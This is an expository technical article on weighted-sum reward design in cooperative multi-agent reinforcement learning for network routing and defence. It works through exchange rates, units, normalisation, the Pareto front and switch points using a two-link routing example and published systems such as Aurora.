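# Weighted-sum rewards in cooperative multi-agent systems

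## Agents, rewards and the weighted sum

A weighted-sum reward is a single number that scores a learning program on several goals. The designer measures each quantity that matters, multiplies it by a fixed number (its weight) and adds up the results, counting desirable quantities as positive and undesirable ones as negative. Engineers also call this method linear scalarisation. They often use it in computer networks, where an operator wants high throughput (data delivered per second), low latency (delay), little packet loss and few security incidents, but usually cannot fully achieve all four. In many such networks, control is split among routers, base stations or drones that each run their own learning program, and performance depends on what they all do together.

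### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, without being given the right answers. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number computed from a formula the designer wrote. For a router, the observation might be the length of its queues and the recent delay on each outgoing link, and the action might be to forward a packet over one of those links.

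A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It can be as simple as "if more than 50 packets are waiting for link A, use link B", or it can be a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Learning means adjusting the policy to get more reward.

What counts is reward over time. A router that puts every packet on the shortest path gets quick deliveries now and a full queue a moment later. Learning algorithms therefore aim to maximise the return, which is the total reward collected over time. In a network that runs indefinitely that total could grow without limit, so designers usually discount later rewards. Yamin and Permuter (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Network Routing in Integrated Access Backhaul Networks*, give the standard formula:

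G = r1 + γ × r2 + γ² × r3 + …

Here r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A reward of 1 per step gives a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Because traffic is partly random, algorithms maximise the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

The discount factor γ acts as an implicit extra weight on any penalty that arrives late, as the penalty for a security breach may well do. Suppose a router makes a decision every 5 milliseconds and γ is 0.99. A penalty that arrives one second after the action that caused it is 200 steps late, so it counts for only about 13% of its nominal size.

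### Several agents, one outcome

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment, and the result depends on their joint action, the combination of their actions at each step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" only for the case in which all the agents receive one joint reward. The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, all the agents simultaneously choose actions, each based on its own local information. The joint action moves the system to a new state, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets one reward. A solution is a joint policy, which is a set of local policies, one per agent.

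In a real network, agents' views have to be local because information about distant queues takes time to arrive, so no router has an up-to-date picture of the whole network. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues, 2026) simulates this delay with routers that choose new routes every 5 milliseconds. In its five-router example, one router receives the state of two others one step late and that of the remaining two routers two steps late. With such delays, the earlier neural routing methods it tested did not beat ordinary shortest-path routing. The paper's own method did, and it worked best when each router gathered information and made decisions for itself.

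The designer decides what counts as an agent. Yamin and Permuter study wireless networks in which only some base stations have a fibre connection and the rest relay traffic over the air. They treat each packet as an agent for mathematical convenience, although they could have chosen the base stations instead.

The number of possible joint policies grows very fast with the number of agents. If each agent has two actions, sees one of two signals at each step, and makes three decisions, then a single agent has 128 possible policies by the counting rule that Amato gives. Two agents have 16,384 joint policies, and ten agents have about 10²¹, which is too many for any algorithm to try. Designers often make the search easier by letting the algorithm use information from every agent during training, provided that each agent can act alone afterwards. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement.

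### Shared, local and team-average rewards

With several agents, the designer has to decide who receives which number.

A shared reward (also called a team or global reward) is one number, computed from the whole system, that every agent receives. An early example in routing is *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, which dates from the early 2000s but was posted online as a preprint in December 2025. Each time a packet reaches its destination, every router receives the negative of that packet's trip time as its reward. Boltres and colleagues' main objective is the amount of data the whole network delivers at each step.

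A local reward covers only the part of the system near one agent, such as the delay in a router's own queue. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), describes the drawbacks of shared and local rewards. A shared reward encourages cooperation but makes it hard for an agent to work out its own contribution, a difficulty known as credit assignment. A local reward is more informative about the agent's surroundings but encourages selfish behaviour. For example, a router rewarded only for keeping its own queue short can earn that reward by pushing traffic onto a neighbour that is already overloaded.

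Some goals have no good local version. Yamin and Permuter, for example, want as many packets as possible to arrive, but the share that arrives depends on the entire network, and no individual agent can estimate it well.

The team-average reward lies between these two. Each agent has a reward of its own, possibly private, and the team's goal is the mean:

R = (R1 + R2 + … + RN) / N

Suppose two routers have local rewards of 8 and 2, so the average is 5. The first router then finds a route that raises its own reward to 9 but lowers the second router's to −1, so the team average falls to 4. A shared reward is the special case in which all the agents' rewards are identical. In Yamin and Permuter's system, each packet's reward is minus its delay, which includes both the wait in the queue and the time on the link, and the team's reward is the average over all active packets.

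Other designers give every agent the sum of the local rewards. *Temporally Consistent Graph Q-Networks for Intelligent Network Control* (2026) does this for mobile-phone antennas that can sleep to save power. Each agent is one sector of the network. It earns 1 for sleeping while throughput stays good and loses a set penalty if its sleep makes throughput poor. The sum is N times the average, where N is the number of agents, so both rank policies in the same order as long as N is fixed. The rankings can differ if N varies, as it does when the agents are packets.

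### From many goals to one number

All of this leaves open what goes into the reward, and a single measurement is rarely enough. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with a chapter on communication networks, lists what can go wrong. If the reward is throughput alone, the agent can increase congestion. With latency alone it can starve low-priority traffic. And if the reward counts only energy saved, refusing to serve anyone scores well. Designers respond by putting several terms into one formula:

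R = w1 × throughput − w2 × latency − w3 × loss − w4 × security cost

Each weight w is zero or larger, and the signs show which quantities the designer wants to increase and which to reduce. The security cost might be a count of incidents or an estimate of the harm from attacks, interception and link failures.

Published systems use the same weighted-sum form with different terms. The reward for a link in *An Intelligent SDWN Routing Algorithm Based on Network Situational Awareness* (2023) is weighted spare bandwidth minus weighted delay, packet errors, distance and packet loss. The system then adds up the rewards of all the links, but this second sum is over parts of the network rather than goals, so it is not a weighted sum in the sense meant here. In *QoS and Jamming-Aware Wireless Networking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), throughput has a weight of 15, delay has a weight of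 1, and the terms for jamming and eavesdropping have weights between 3 and 5. The designers chose these weights to put throughput first.

The formula is used mainly because ordinary learning algorithms need a single number as the reward. Q-learning, one of the most widely used, keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. If each estimate were a pair of numbers, such as throughput and delay, there might be no highest one. An action that yields 90 Mbps with 30 milliseconds of delay can't be ranked against one that yields 60 Mbps with 10 milliseconds until somebody decides how much throughput a millisecond of delay is worth. Choosing the weights settles this in advance, so any standard algorithm can be used.

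A weighted sum also has a convenient mathematical property. A designer usually cares about totals over a day or a month, but the agent receives its reward step by step. With a weighted sum the two always agree, because the order of weighting and adding makes no difference:

return of R = w1 × (return of throughput) − w2 × (return of latency) − …

Many other formulas lack this property. Suppose an operator needs throughput to average at least 80 Mbps over the day and gains nothing from a higher average. Whether one slow minute matters then depends on throughput in all the other minutes, so no fixed score for that minute can be right. Rădulescu and colleagues note that such non-linear preferences typically make the problem intractable for methods designed for a single reward.

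A weighted sum depends only on averages, so it gives equal scores to a network with 6 incidents every day and a network with none on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth. Many operators would prefer one to the other. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026), on protecting networks of connected devices, starts from a weighted sum of security, latency, controller load and operating cost. It then raises the penalties on signs of extreme trouble, such as peaks in the controller's backlog, because they are hard to see in an average.

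Adding the terms together also discards information. An agent that receives only the total cannot tell whether a reward of 50 came from 60 points of throughput minus 10 points of penalties or from 90 minus 40.

The reward hypothesis is a more general claim behind the practical case. It holds that maximising one accumulated number can express everything we mean by a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. A network designer who uses a single reward is therefore already making an assumption about what the operator wants, and using fixed weights adds a stronger one.

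For a team of agents, the weights apply to the team's results. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) write the value of a joint policy as the weighted sum of the team's expected returns on each objective. Changing the weights may change which joint policy is best, and a switch point is the value of a weight at which this happens.

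### A running example

In this example, a team of routers can send traffic over two links. One is fast and carries useful traffic, but attackers are more likely to reach it. The other is protected but slow. The table shows three joint policies the team could follow. The figures are invented and stay the same each time the example appears.

| Policy | What the routers do | Throughput | Security incidents |
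|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | Send everything over the risky link | 100 Mbps | 10 a day |
| Selective | Use the risky link for some traffic and the protected link for the rest | 85 Mbps | 6 a day |
| Never fast | Send everything over the protected link | 40 Mbps | 0 a day |

To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out latency and packet loss, so the reward has two terms:

R = w1 × throughput − w4 × incidents

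No row of the table is better than another on both counts. Moving from "always fast" to "selective" loses 15 Mbps and avoids 4 incidents a day. Moving from "selective" to "never fast" loses another 45 Mbps and avoids the remaining 6. An operator could reasonably choose any of the three, depending on how serious an incident is.

Suppose the operator wants "selective". The designer then needs to find which values of w1 and w4, if any, give that policy the highest score. This is an arithmetic problem, and it would be the same if one program controlled every router. But even with the right weights, the routers might not learn "selective", because each has a partial and slightly outdated view of the network and learns from a reward that depends on what all the others are doing.

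## How the terms, units and weights are set

To build a weighted-sum reward, a designer decides what to measure, which units to use, whether to rescale the measurements and when to apply each term. The designer sets the weights last, and they can be interpreted only in light of those earlier decisions.

The first decision is often hardest for security, because a router cannot count unnoticed attacks the way it can time its own packets. *Agentic-SecPBFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of mobile wireless devices that vote on which records to accept, although attackers control some of the devices. In simulated training the designers know which devices are hostile, so an agent gains reward for each attack it correctly detects and loses some for each false alarm. On a live network nobody knows which devices are hostile, so the agent earns a security reward only when it has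 evidence that others can verify, such as an invalid signature. The security term therefore measures different things in the two settings, although its name and weight are the same.

### Units and exchange rates

If the operator of the two-link network would give up 5 Mbps of throughput to have one fewer incident a day, the designer can set w1 = 1 and w4 = 5. Dividing w4 by w1 gives the exchange rate, which is the amount of one quantity that offsets one unit of another in the reward. Here it is 5 Mbps per daily incident. Weights of 2 and 10 would give the same exchange rate and therefore rank every policy in the same order.

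Now suppose a colleague changes the software to report throughput in gigabits per second and leaves the weights alone.

| Policy | Score with throughput in Mbps | Score with throughput in Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100 − 50 = 50 | 0.1 − 50 = −49.9 |
| Selective | 85 − 30 = 55 | 0.085 − 30 = −29.915 |
| Never fast | 40 − 0 = 40 | 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 |

The best policy changes from "selective" to "never fast", although the network and the operator's wishes are the same. The exchange rate is now 5 Gbps per incident, which is 50 times the capacity the team uses. Setting w1 to 1,000 would correct the exchange rate.

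*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025) uses the reward α × throughput − β × latency, with a tuned latency penalty. In a formula like this, β has to be 1,000 times larger if latency is in seconds than if it is in milliseconds to give the same penalty.

### A worked example: Aurora

Aurora is a program that decides how fast a sender should put packets onto an internet connection, a task known as congestion control. It is a single agent, but the arithmetic of its reward is the same as for a team. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it with this formula:

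R = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of sent packets that the receiver never acknowledges. Loss has the largest weight, which might suggest that Aurora's designers cared about it most. The exchange rates give a different picture:

- One percentage point of loss costs 2000 × 0.01 = 20 points, the same as 2 packets per second of throughput.
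- Ten milliseconds of latency cost 1000 × 0.01 = 10 points, the same as 1 packet per second.

The effect of each weight depends on how much the quantity it multiplies can vary. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links with the ranges below.

| Term | Range on the training links | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Capacity of 100 to 500 packets per second | Up to 1,000 on the slowest link and 5,000 on the fastest |
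| Latency | 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for the link itself | −50 to −500, before any queueing |
| Loss | 0 to 5% at random | 0 to −100, before any loss from congestion |

The term with the smallest weight can therefore contribute the most, but a long queue can make the latency penalty larger. Some training links had room for almost 3,000 waiting packets. On a link that carries 100 packets per second, a full queue of that size adds about 30 seconds of delay. The penalty would be about 30,000 points, compared with a reward of 1,000 for using the link fully, so the latency term stops Aurora from sending too fast on links with long queues. Where the queue holds only a couple of packets, there is hardly any delay to penalise, and the loss term has to limit the sending rate instead.

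The loss term strongly discourages sending above capacity only on slow links. Suppose a sender exceeds the capacity of a short-queue link by 10%. One packet in eleven is lost, or about 9%, which lowers the reward by 182 points. That is 18% of the 1,000 points available for throughput on a link of 100 packets per second, but less than 0.2% of the 100,000 available on a link of 10,000 packets per second. Sending 1% below capacity lowers the reward by 10 points on the slow link and 1,000 on the fast one. With the same weights, a sender that is unsure of the capacity should therefore err towards sending too slowly on the slow link and too fast on the fast one.

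Jay and colleagues acknowledged this dependence. They scaled each term so that models would balance throughput and latency in their particular training settings. They then tested the finished program, Aurora, on links of up to 128 Mbps (about 10,700 packets per second), more than 20 times as fast as any in training. Aurora used nearly all the capacity at every speed, with far less delay than the standard method, TCP CUBIC.

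A policy that Aurora learns on slow links can carry over to fast ones. Its observations are ratios and trends, such as current latency divided by the lowest latency seen so far, and its actions raise or lower the sending rate by a percentage. This does not show that the weights suit fast links, because a trained policy no longer uses its reward. Retraining on fast links with the same three weights might not work as well, because the reward itself is not scale-free. One remedy is to use the logarithm of throughput in the reward, so that a 1% change counts equally on every link. Jay and colleagues note that other congestion-control methods of the time used logarithms and exponents, but they chose the linear form.

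Mbrice and Liu (2026) copied the formula exactly for their baseline in *Fair-Aurora*, a study of how Aurora shares a link with other traffic, before trying heavier loss weights. They point out that random loss of up to 5% produces a penalty of up to 100 points per decision, and they suggest that this taught their agents to back off quickly. But random loss is the same fraction of packets at any sending rate, so it lowers every policy's score equally, and that part of the penalty can't have taught the agents anything. The relevant range for setting a weight is how far the agent's own choices can move the quantity being weighted.

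### Normalisation

Designers often try to escape the problem of units by normalising, which means rescaling every quantity to a common range, such as 0 to 1. The usual formula is:

normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The units cancel out, but the exchange rate between the terms now depends on the minimum and maximum chosen for each, instead of on the units, even when both weights are 0.5. In the two-link example, incidents range from 0 to 10 a day and throughput from 40 to 100 Mbps. With equal weights, one incident is a tenth of its range and offsets a tenth of the throughput range, so the exchange rate is 6 Mbps per incident and "selective" scores highest. If the designer sets the throughput range to 0 to 100 Mbps instead, because a link can in principle carry nothing, the exchange rate rises to 10 Mbps per incident and "never fast" scores highest, although the weights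 are still equal.

Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, give a fuller example from a simulated network under attack. The defending agent gains 1 point if it wins and loses 1 if it fails. Quality of service adds between −1 and 1. Each kind of unnecessary action, such as cutting off a computer that was never infected, adds a penalty between −1 and 0. The designers then rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, the difference between the worst and the best service is 2 points, the same as the difference between losing and winning. An operator might agree that the two matter equally, but this is a substantive judgement, and it comes from the choice of ranges rather than from an explicit weight.

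Rescaling can also erase differences. For another set of tasks, the same researchers convert a penalty measure x into a reward with a curve:

r = 1 / (2e^(x²)), plus 0.5 if the agent achieves its goal

This works well when x is built from ratios, such as the share of steps on which the agent intervened. Molina-Markham and colleagues warn that for larger whole numbers the reward may fall to zero too quickly. If x were a raw count, the first part of the formula would be about 0.18 for one bad event, 0.009 for two and 0.00006 for three, so an agent would have almost no reason to prefer three bad events to ten.

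### When each term is charged

A term's weight also depends on how often the term enters the reward. Suppose the routers in the two-link example make a decision every 5 milliseconds, or 17.28 million decisions a day. If the program adds throughput in Mbps at every step but subtracts 5 points only when an incident occurs, "always fast" loses 50 points a day for its ten incidents. It also gains 15 points more than "selective" at each step, or about 259 million a day, so the incident term has almost no effect on the comparison. To keep the intended exchange rate of 5 Mbps per daily incident, the penalty for one incident has to be 5 × 17.28 million, or 86.4 million points.

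The designer could instead penalize risk at every step by estimating the current number of incidents per day and multiplying it by 5. This keeps the numbers moderate and gives the agent immediate feedback, but the agent learns to reduce an estimate that may be wrong.

If the reward subtracts the delay of every packet, doubling the traffic doubles the penalty even if no packet gets slower. The agent can then raise its score by turning traffic away, unless the reward for each delivery exceeds the penalty for its delay. Subtracting the average delay per packet avoids this, although the average doesn't distinguish a busy network from an idle one.

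Agents with the same reward formula can also receive rewards at different rates. Mbrice and Liu describe earlier work by Yen and colleagues on Wi-Fi connections, in which every sender had the same formula but those with short round-trip times received rewards more often. These senders collected more reward per second and crowded out senders with longer round-trip times.

### Risk scores added along a path

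Many designers have no counts of security incidents, so they use a risk score for each part of the network. In *Achieving Network Resilience through Graph Neural Network-enabled Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose two routes at once through networks of 20 and 50 nodes. Each node has a security score, based on its share of attack traffic, and a communication cost, both from 1 to 200. The reward is the negative of the sum of both numbers over every node on both routes, minus a penalty for each node the routes share.

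The formula has no visible weight on security, but it still counts one point of risk the same as one point of communication cost. It includes no reason why the riskiest node should be exactly as undesirable as the one with the highest communication cost, though the matching ranges make this look natural.

Adding the scores also penalises length. Leaving communication costs aside, a path through two nodes that each score 150 has a total of 300, while a path through five nodes that each score 70 has a total of 350. The shorter path wins even though each of its nodes is more than twice as risky. For communication cost, addition makes sense, because delays along a path really do add up. Risks combine differently. If each node fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure on a path is:

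1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

Whether the sum then ranks the two paths correctly depends on what the scores stand for:

| Meaning of the score | Two nodes scored 150 | Five nodes scored 70 | Safer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 would mean certain compromise | 28% | 30% | Two nodes |
| 200 means certain compromise | 94% | 88% | Five nodes |

Adding the nodes' probabilities of compromise approximates a path's risk well when every probability is small, but it can rank paths in the wrong order when the probabilities are large. A designer who has real probabilities can fix this by scoring each node as −log(1 − p), so that the path with the lowest total is also the one least likely to suffer a compromise. This still assumes that nodes are compromised independently. If one stolen password opens all five nodes on the longer path, that path is hardly riskier than a single node, and the sum overstates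 its risk.

### Rewards for security events

Other designers assign points to events. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) simulates a network in which one agent attacks and three agents each defend a zone. Every scenario has its own table of weights. In the ransomware scenario, a defender earns 5 points for isolating a compromised computer and loses 2 for isolating a clean one.

These two numbers imply a level of suspicion at which a defender should act. If the chance that a computer is compromised is p, isolating it earns on average:

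5 × p − 2 × (1 − p)

The expected reward for isolating a computer is positive when p, the probability that it is compromised, is above 2/7, or about 29%. A defender that follows these weights will isolate many computers that are probably clean. That might be reasonable for ransomware, which spreads quickly. A threshold of 29% is easier to judge than weights of +5 and −2. An operator who wanted defenders to act only when compromise was more likely than not would need weights of equal size.

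The threshold leaves out energy use and future effects. Every action in NetForge carries a penalty proportional to the energy it uses, and a penalty of k points raises the threshold to (2 + k)/7, or 36% when k is 0.5. Isolating a compromised computer can interrupt an attack in progress, which makes early action worth more than the 5 points. Jankowski also adds harmless events to the logs that defenders read, so that defenders can't do well by isolating everything.

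Two other scenarios include industrial controllers, the small computers that run physical machinery. If the attacker physically destroys one, the attacker gains 10,000 points and the defenders lose 10,000. An action that lowers the chance of destruction by one in 10,000 is therefore worth one point to the defenders. Jankowski sets this weight to zero in scenarios without these controllers, so that catastrophic damage dominates the return only where it can happen.

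The 10,000 and the 5 come from different scenarios, and Jankowski warns that raw rewards are not comparable between scenarios, so the figures don't show that one controller is worth 2,000 correct isolations. For reporting, NetForge provides a version of the reward scaled to the range −1 to 1 with the tanh function, which flattens at both ends. Anyone training on tanh-scaled rewards would need to rescale the raw values first, because tanh turns 5 into 0.9999 and 10,000 into 1, which makes them almost indistinguishable.

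### Counting the same harm twice

When one event affects several terms, its total effect on the reward is the sum of its effects on each term. Aurora's reward is a mild example. If a link of 100 packets per second is running at capacity and random loss rises by one percentage point, the loss term lowers the reward by 20 points. The lost packets also reduce throughput by 1 packet per second, which lowers the reward by another 10 points. The total penalty is 30 points, 50% more than the penalty from the loss term alone.

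In the voting system that Luo and colleagues designed, the overlap is larger. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms, for consensus, security and liveness (whether the system keeps making progress). A failed vote brings a large penalty under consensus. Each step on which voting stalls brings a small penalty under liveness, and replacing the device that leads the vote brings a larger one. One failure that stalls voting for s steps and ends in a replacement therefore costs:

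w1 × (failure penalty) + w3 × (s × stall penalty + replacement penalty)

Luo and colleagues tuned the three weights to put security and correctness ahead of performance. But failed votes also incur liveness penalties, so w1 alone does not show how much the reward discourages failure. The total penalty for a failed vote also rises with the length of the stall, which the agent may not control.

Overlap between terms is sometimes justified. The routing reward from Li and colleagues counts a node on both routes in both sums and again in the penalty for sharing. Counting it in both sums is sensible because two streams of traffic are exposed to that node, and the sharing penalty is meant to cover a separate harm, the extra load on one device. But if the communication cost already reflects load, the reward penalizes that load twice. A designer can check for this by listing every penalty that a single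 event would trigger and asking whether the operator would accept the total.

### Weights that depend on the traffic

One exchange rate may not suit every user. A video call needs low delay, while a large file transfer mostly needs throughput. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues built a routing system that gives each kind of traffic its own weights, described in *RS-MADDPG* (2025). The three weights always add up to 1:

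| Traffic | Throughput weight | Delay weight | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to throughput | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive to delay | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive to loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The ratio of the delay weight to the throughput weight rises from one third in the first row to three in the second. Offsetting a given increase in delay therefore takes nine times as large a gain in throughput, whatever the units.

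The simulated results changed modestly in the intended direction. When all three kinds of traffic took turns on the network, throughput was 75 Mbps for the traffic that needed it most and 72 to 73 Mbps for the rest. Delay was 132 milliseconds for delay-sensitive traffic and 144 to 145 for the others. Packet loss fell from 6% to 3% for loss-sensitive traffic.

The new weights may not fully explain the lower delay. Another multi-agent method in the same test, which did not adjust its weights to the traffic, also had its lowest delay on delay-sensitive traffic, at 144 milliseconds compared with 155 and 158 on the other types. That gap is about as large as the one in *RS-MADDPG*, so the traffic itself may be the cause. The evidence that the new weights reduced loss is stronger, since the other method's loss fell only from 7 or 8% to 6%.

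Giving each type of traffic its own weights also determines how much one user's delay counts against another's. Suppose the weight on delay is three times as large for video calls as for file transfers. If a team's reward adds up the scores of all its traffic, routers that learn from that total will slow down a file transfer to reduce delay on a call. The operator may want this, but the designer should decide it deliberately.

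### Weights that only set the scale

Weights are sometimes chosen to keep training stable rather than to reflect how much each goal matters. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, Rogalski and Welikala (2026) train agents to patrol a network and try to keep information about every node up to date. The reward has three terms, each with a weight of 0.05. The researchers chose this value because larger weights made training unstable, judging by the shape of the reward curves.

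Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the exchange rates between terms, so the best policy stays the same. It can still affect what the agents learn in practice, because large rewards can cause large, erratic updates to a neural network. Shrinking all the weights together is therefore a legitimate way to steady training, but shrinking only the term that causes the large updates also changes the trade-off.

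The three terms in Rogalski and Welikala's formula all have a weight of 0.05, but they are not equally important. A collision between agents scores −3, which lowers the weighted reward by 0.15 points. A second term is a running count that rises by 1 on each step an agent spends at a node that still needs attention, and falls by 1 otherwise. After 100 useful steps in a row, the count adds 5 points on every step, as much as 33 collisions would subtract. The remaining term compares an episode's uncertainty, summed over all nodes and time steps, with the average of recent episodes, so it tends to grow with the size of the network and the length of the run. The size of the collision penalty relative to the other terms therefore changes during an episode and from one network to another.

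## Which behaviours a weighted sum can select

Once a designer has chosen the terms and their units, the weights affect behaviour in only one way: they determine which of the available policies scores highest. In the two-link example, it is simplest to give throughput a weight of 1 and charge w Mbps for each daily incident, which makes w the exchange rate:

R = throughput − w × incidents

### Policies as points

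A designer can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average results. With incidents per day on the horizontal axis and throughput on the vertical axis, "never fast" is at (0, 40), "selective" is at (6, 85) and "always fast" is at (10, 100). Moving up or to the left is an improvement.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. "Selective" would dominate a fourth policy with 80 Mbps and 7 incidents a day, so an operator would have no reason to choose the fourth. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies in the example are on it.

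The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Each of its corners is a policy. For a given w, all points with the same score lie on a straight line:

throughput = score + w × incidents

The slope of the line is w, and a higher score moves the line up without tilting it. The best policy is where the line last touches the hull as it moves up. This is at a corner or, if the line is parallel to an edge, along that whole edge, including its corners. So for fixed weights there is always a corner with the highest score. The same argument holds with three or more objectives, where the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

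Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for long-run averages in systems with finitely many states and actions. The corners are deterministic policies, which never choose an action at random. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), discounted returns have the same geometry.

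### Switch points

"Always fast" scores 100 − 10w, "selective" scores 85 − 6w, and "never fast" scores 40 for any w. "Always fast" and "selective" tie when 100 − 10w = 85 − 6w, which gives the first switch point, w = 3.75. "Selective" and "never fast" tie when 85 − 6w = 40, which gives the second, w = 7.5.

| Charge per incident (w) | Always fast | Selective | Never fast | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
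| 2 | 80 | 73 | 40 | Always fast |
| 3.75 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 40 | Tie: always fast and selective |
| 6 | 40 | 49 | 40 | Selective |
| 7.5 | 25 | 40 | 40 | Tie: selective and never fast |
| 9 | 10 | 31 | 40 | Never fast |

The operator who wants "selective" can therefore have it with any charge between 3.75 and 7.5 Mbps per incident.

The switch points are also the slopes of the hull's edges. Moving from "never fast" to "selective" adds 7.5 Mbps per extra incident, and moving from "selective" to "always fast" adds 3.75 Mbps. Each move raises the weighted sum only if it adds more throughput per extra incident than the penalty w.

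A plot of the best achievable score against w is a chain of straight segments. It starts at 100, falls by 10 per unit of w until w reaches 3.75, falls by 6 per unit until w reaches 7.5, and then stays at 40. The rate of fall is the number of daily incidents under the best policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the same shape for weighted sums in general.

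As w increases, the best score changes gradually, while the best policy switches abruptly at certain values. The best policy remains "selective" as w nearly doubles from 3.8 to 7.4. Raising w from 7.4 to 7.6 then changes the best policy, which cuts throughput from 85 to 40 Mbps and incidents from 6 to 0. The best score falls only from 40.6 to 40, so someone who monitors only the total reward would hardly notice the change. Near a switch point, two very different policies have almost the same score, so a small error in measuring incidents can decide which one the routers learn.

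The jumps are this large because the example has only three policies. Luo and Pappas show that neighbouring corners differ in their action in exactly one state, so a system with many states can have many corners close together. In their own example, a sensor with limited energy decides when to transmit, and each corner on the front is a threshold rule. As the penalty for transmitting rises, the best threshold moves up in steps, some of which may be small. Changing the action in one state can still have a large effect if the system spends much of its time in that state.

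### What positive weights guarantee

If every weight is strictly positive, the highest-scoring policy is always on the Pareto front. If another policy dominated it, that policy would be at least as good on every term and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which is a contradiction. Luo and Pappas prove this for any score that rises whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same.

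The weights must be above zero, because at w = 0 a policy with 100 Mbps and 20 incidents a day would tie with "always fast", even though "always fast" dominates it.

This guarantee is weak. "Always fast" and "never fast" are both on the front, so charges of 0.01 and 1,000 both lead to Pareto-optimal policies, and the operator may find neither acceptable. The guarantee also covers only the quantities in the formula, so if the reward omits latency, the best policy may have far more delay than necessary. Finally, it applies only to the policy with the highest score, which a learning algorithm may fail to find.

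The theorem also leaves open whether every policy on the front is the best one for some set of weights. Luo and Pappas prove that each Pareto-optimal corner has the highest score under some strictly positive weights, but their result does not cover policies on the front that are not corners.

### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose the protected link turns out to be slower than expected when it shares traffic, and "selective" delivers only 70 Mbps, still with 6 incidents a day. None of the three policies dominates another, so all of them are still on the Pareto front. The lowered "selective" now scores 70 − 6w. To beat "always fast" it needs:

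70 − 6w > 100 − 10w, so w > 7.5

To beat "never fast" it needs:

70 − 6w > 40, so w < 5

No value of w satisfies both conditions. The lowered "selective" comes closest at w = 6, where it scores 34 and "always fast" and "never fast" both score 40.

On the plot, the point has dropped below the straight line from "never fast" to "always fast", leaving a dent in the front. That line passes through 76 Mbps at 6 incidents, so 76 Mbps is the lowest throughput at which a weight can select a policy with 6 incidents. The range of weights that can select it narrows as its throughput falls. The range is 3.75 to 7.5 at 85 Mbps and 5.5 to about 6.3 at 78 Mbps. At 76 Mbps only w = 6 remains, and all three policies tie at that weight.

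A weighted sum can select a compromise only if risk has diminishing returns. In the original example, accepting the first 6 incidents gains 7.5 Mbps per incident and accepting the next 4 gains 3.75, so it can make sense to stop after the first 6. When the throughput of "selective" is lowered, the first 6 gain only 5 Mbps each and the next 4 gain 7.5. Any penalty per incident low enough to justify the first 6 then also justifies the next 4.

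Roijers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a little of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client. If the mixed site yields too little in total, no pair of mineral prices makes it the best choice.

### Mixing two policies

The routers have another option, which discussions of this problem often leave out. They could follow "always fast" 60% of the time and "never fast" 40% of the time:

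- Throughput: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 Mbps
- Incidents: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 a day

The mix has the same number of incidents as the lowered "selective" and 6 Mbps more throughput. If the operator cares only about long-run averages and allows mixing, the lowered "selective" is not on the Pareto front, so the operator loses nothing by having no weight that selects it. Mixing fills in every dent in this way. Roijers and colleagues conclude that, when mixing is acceptable, a designer needs only the corners and mixes of them. They say they had not seen this stated explicitly in earlier work.

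No weight makes the mix the only best choice either. Its score is a weighted average of the scores of "always fast" and "never fast", so it can't be higher than the better of the two. At w = 6 it ties with both, and at any other charge one of them scores higher. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) gives the general rule that a single fixed weighted sum, without constraints, never requires random choices. An operator who wants this mix has to specify it another way, for example with a limit on incidents.

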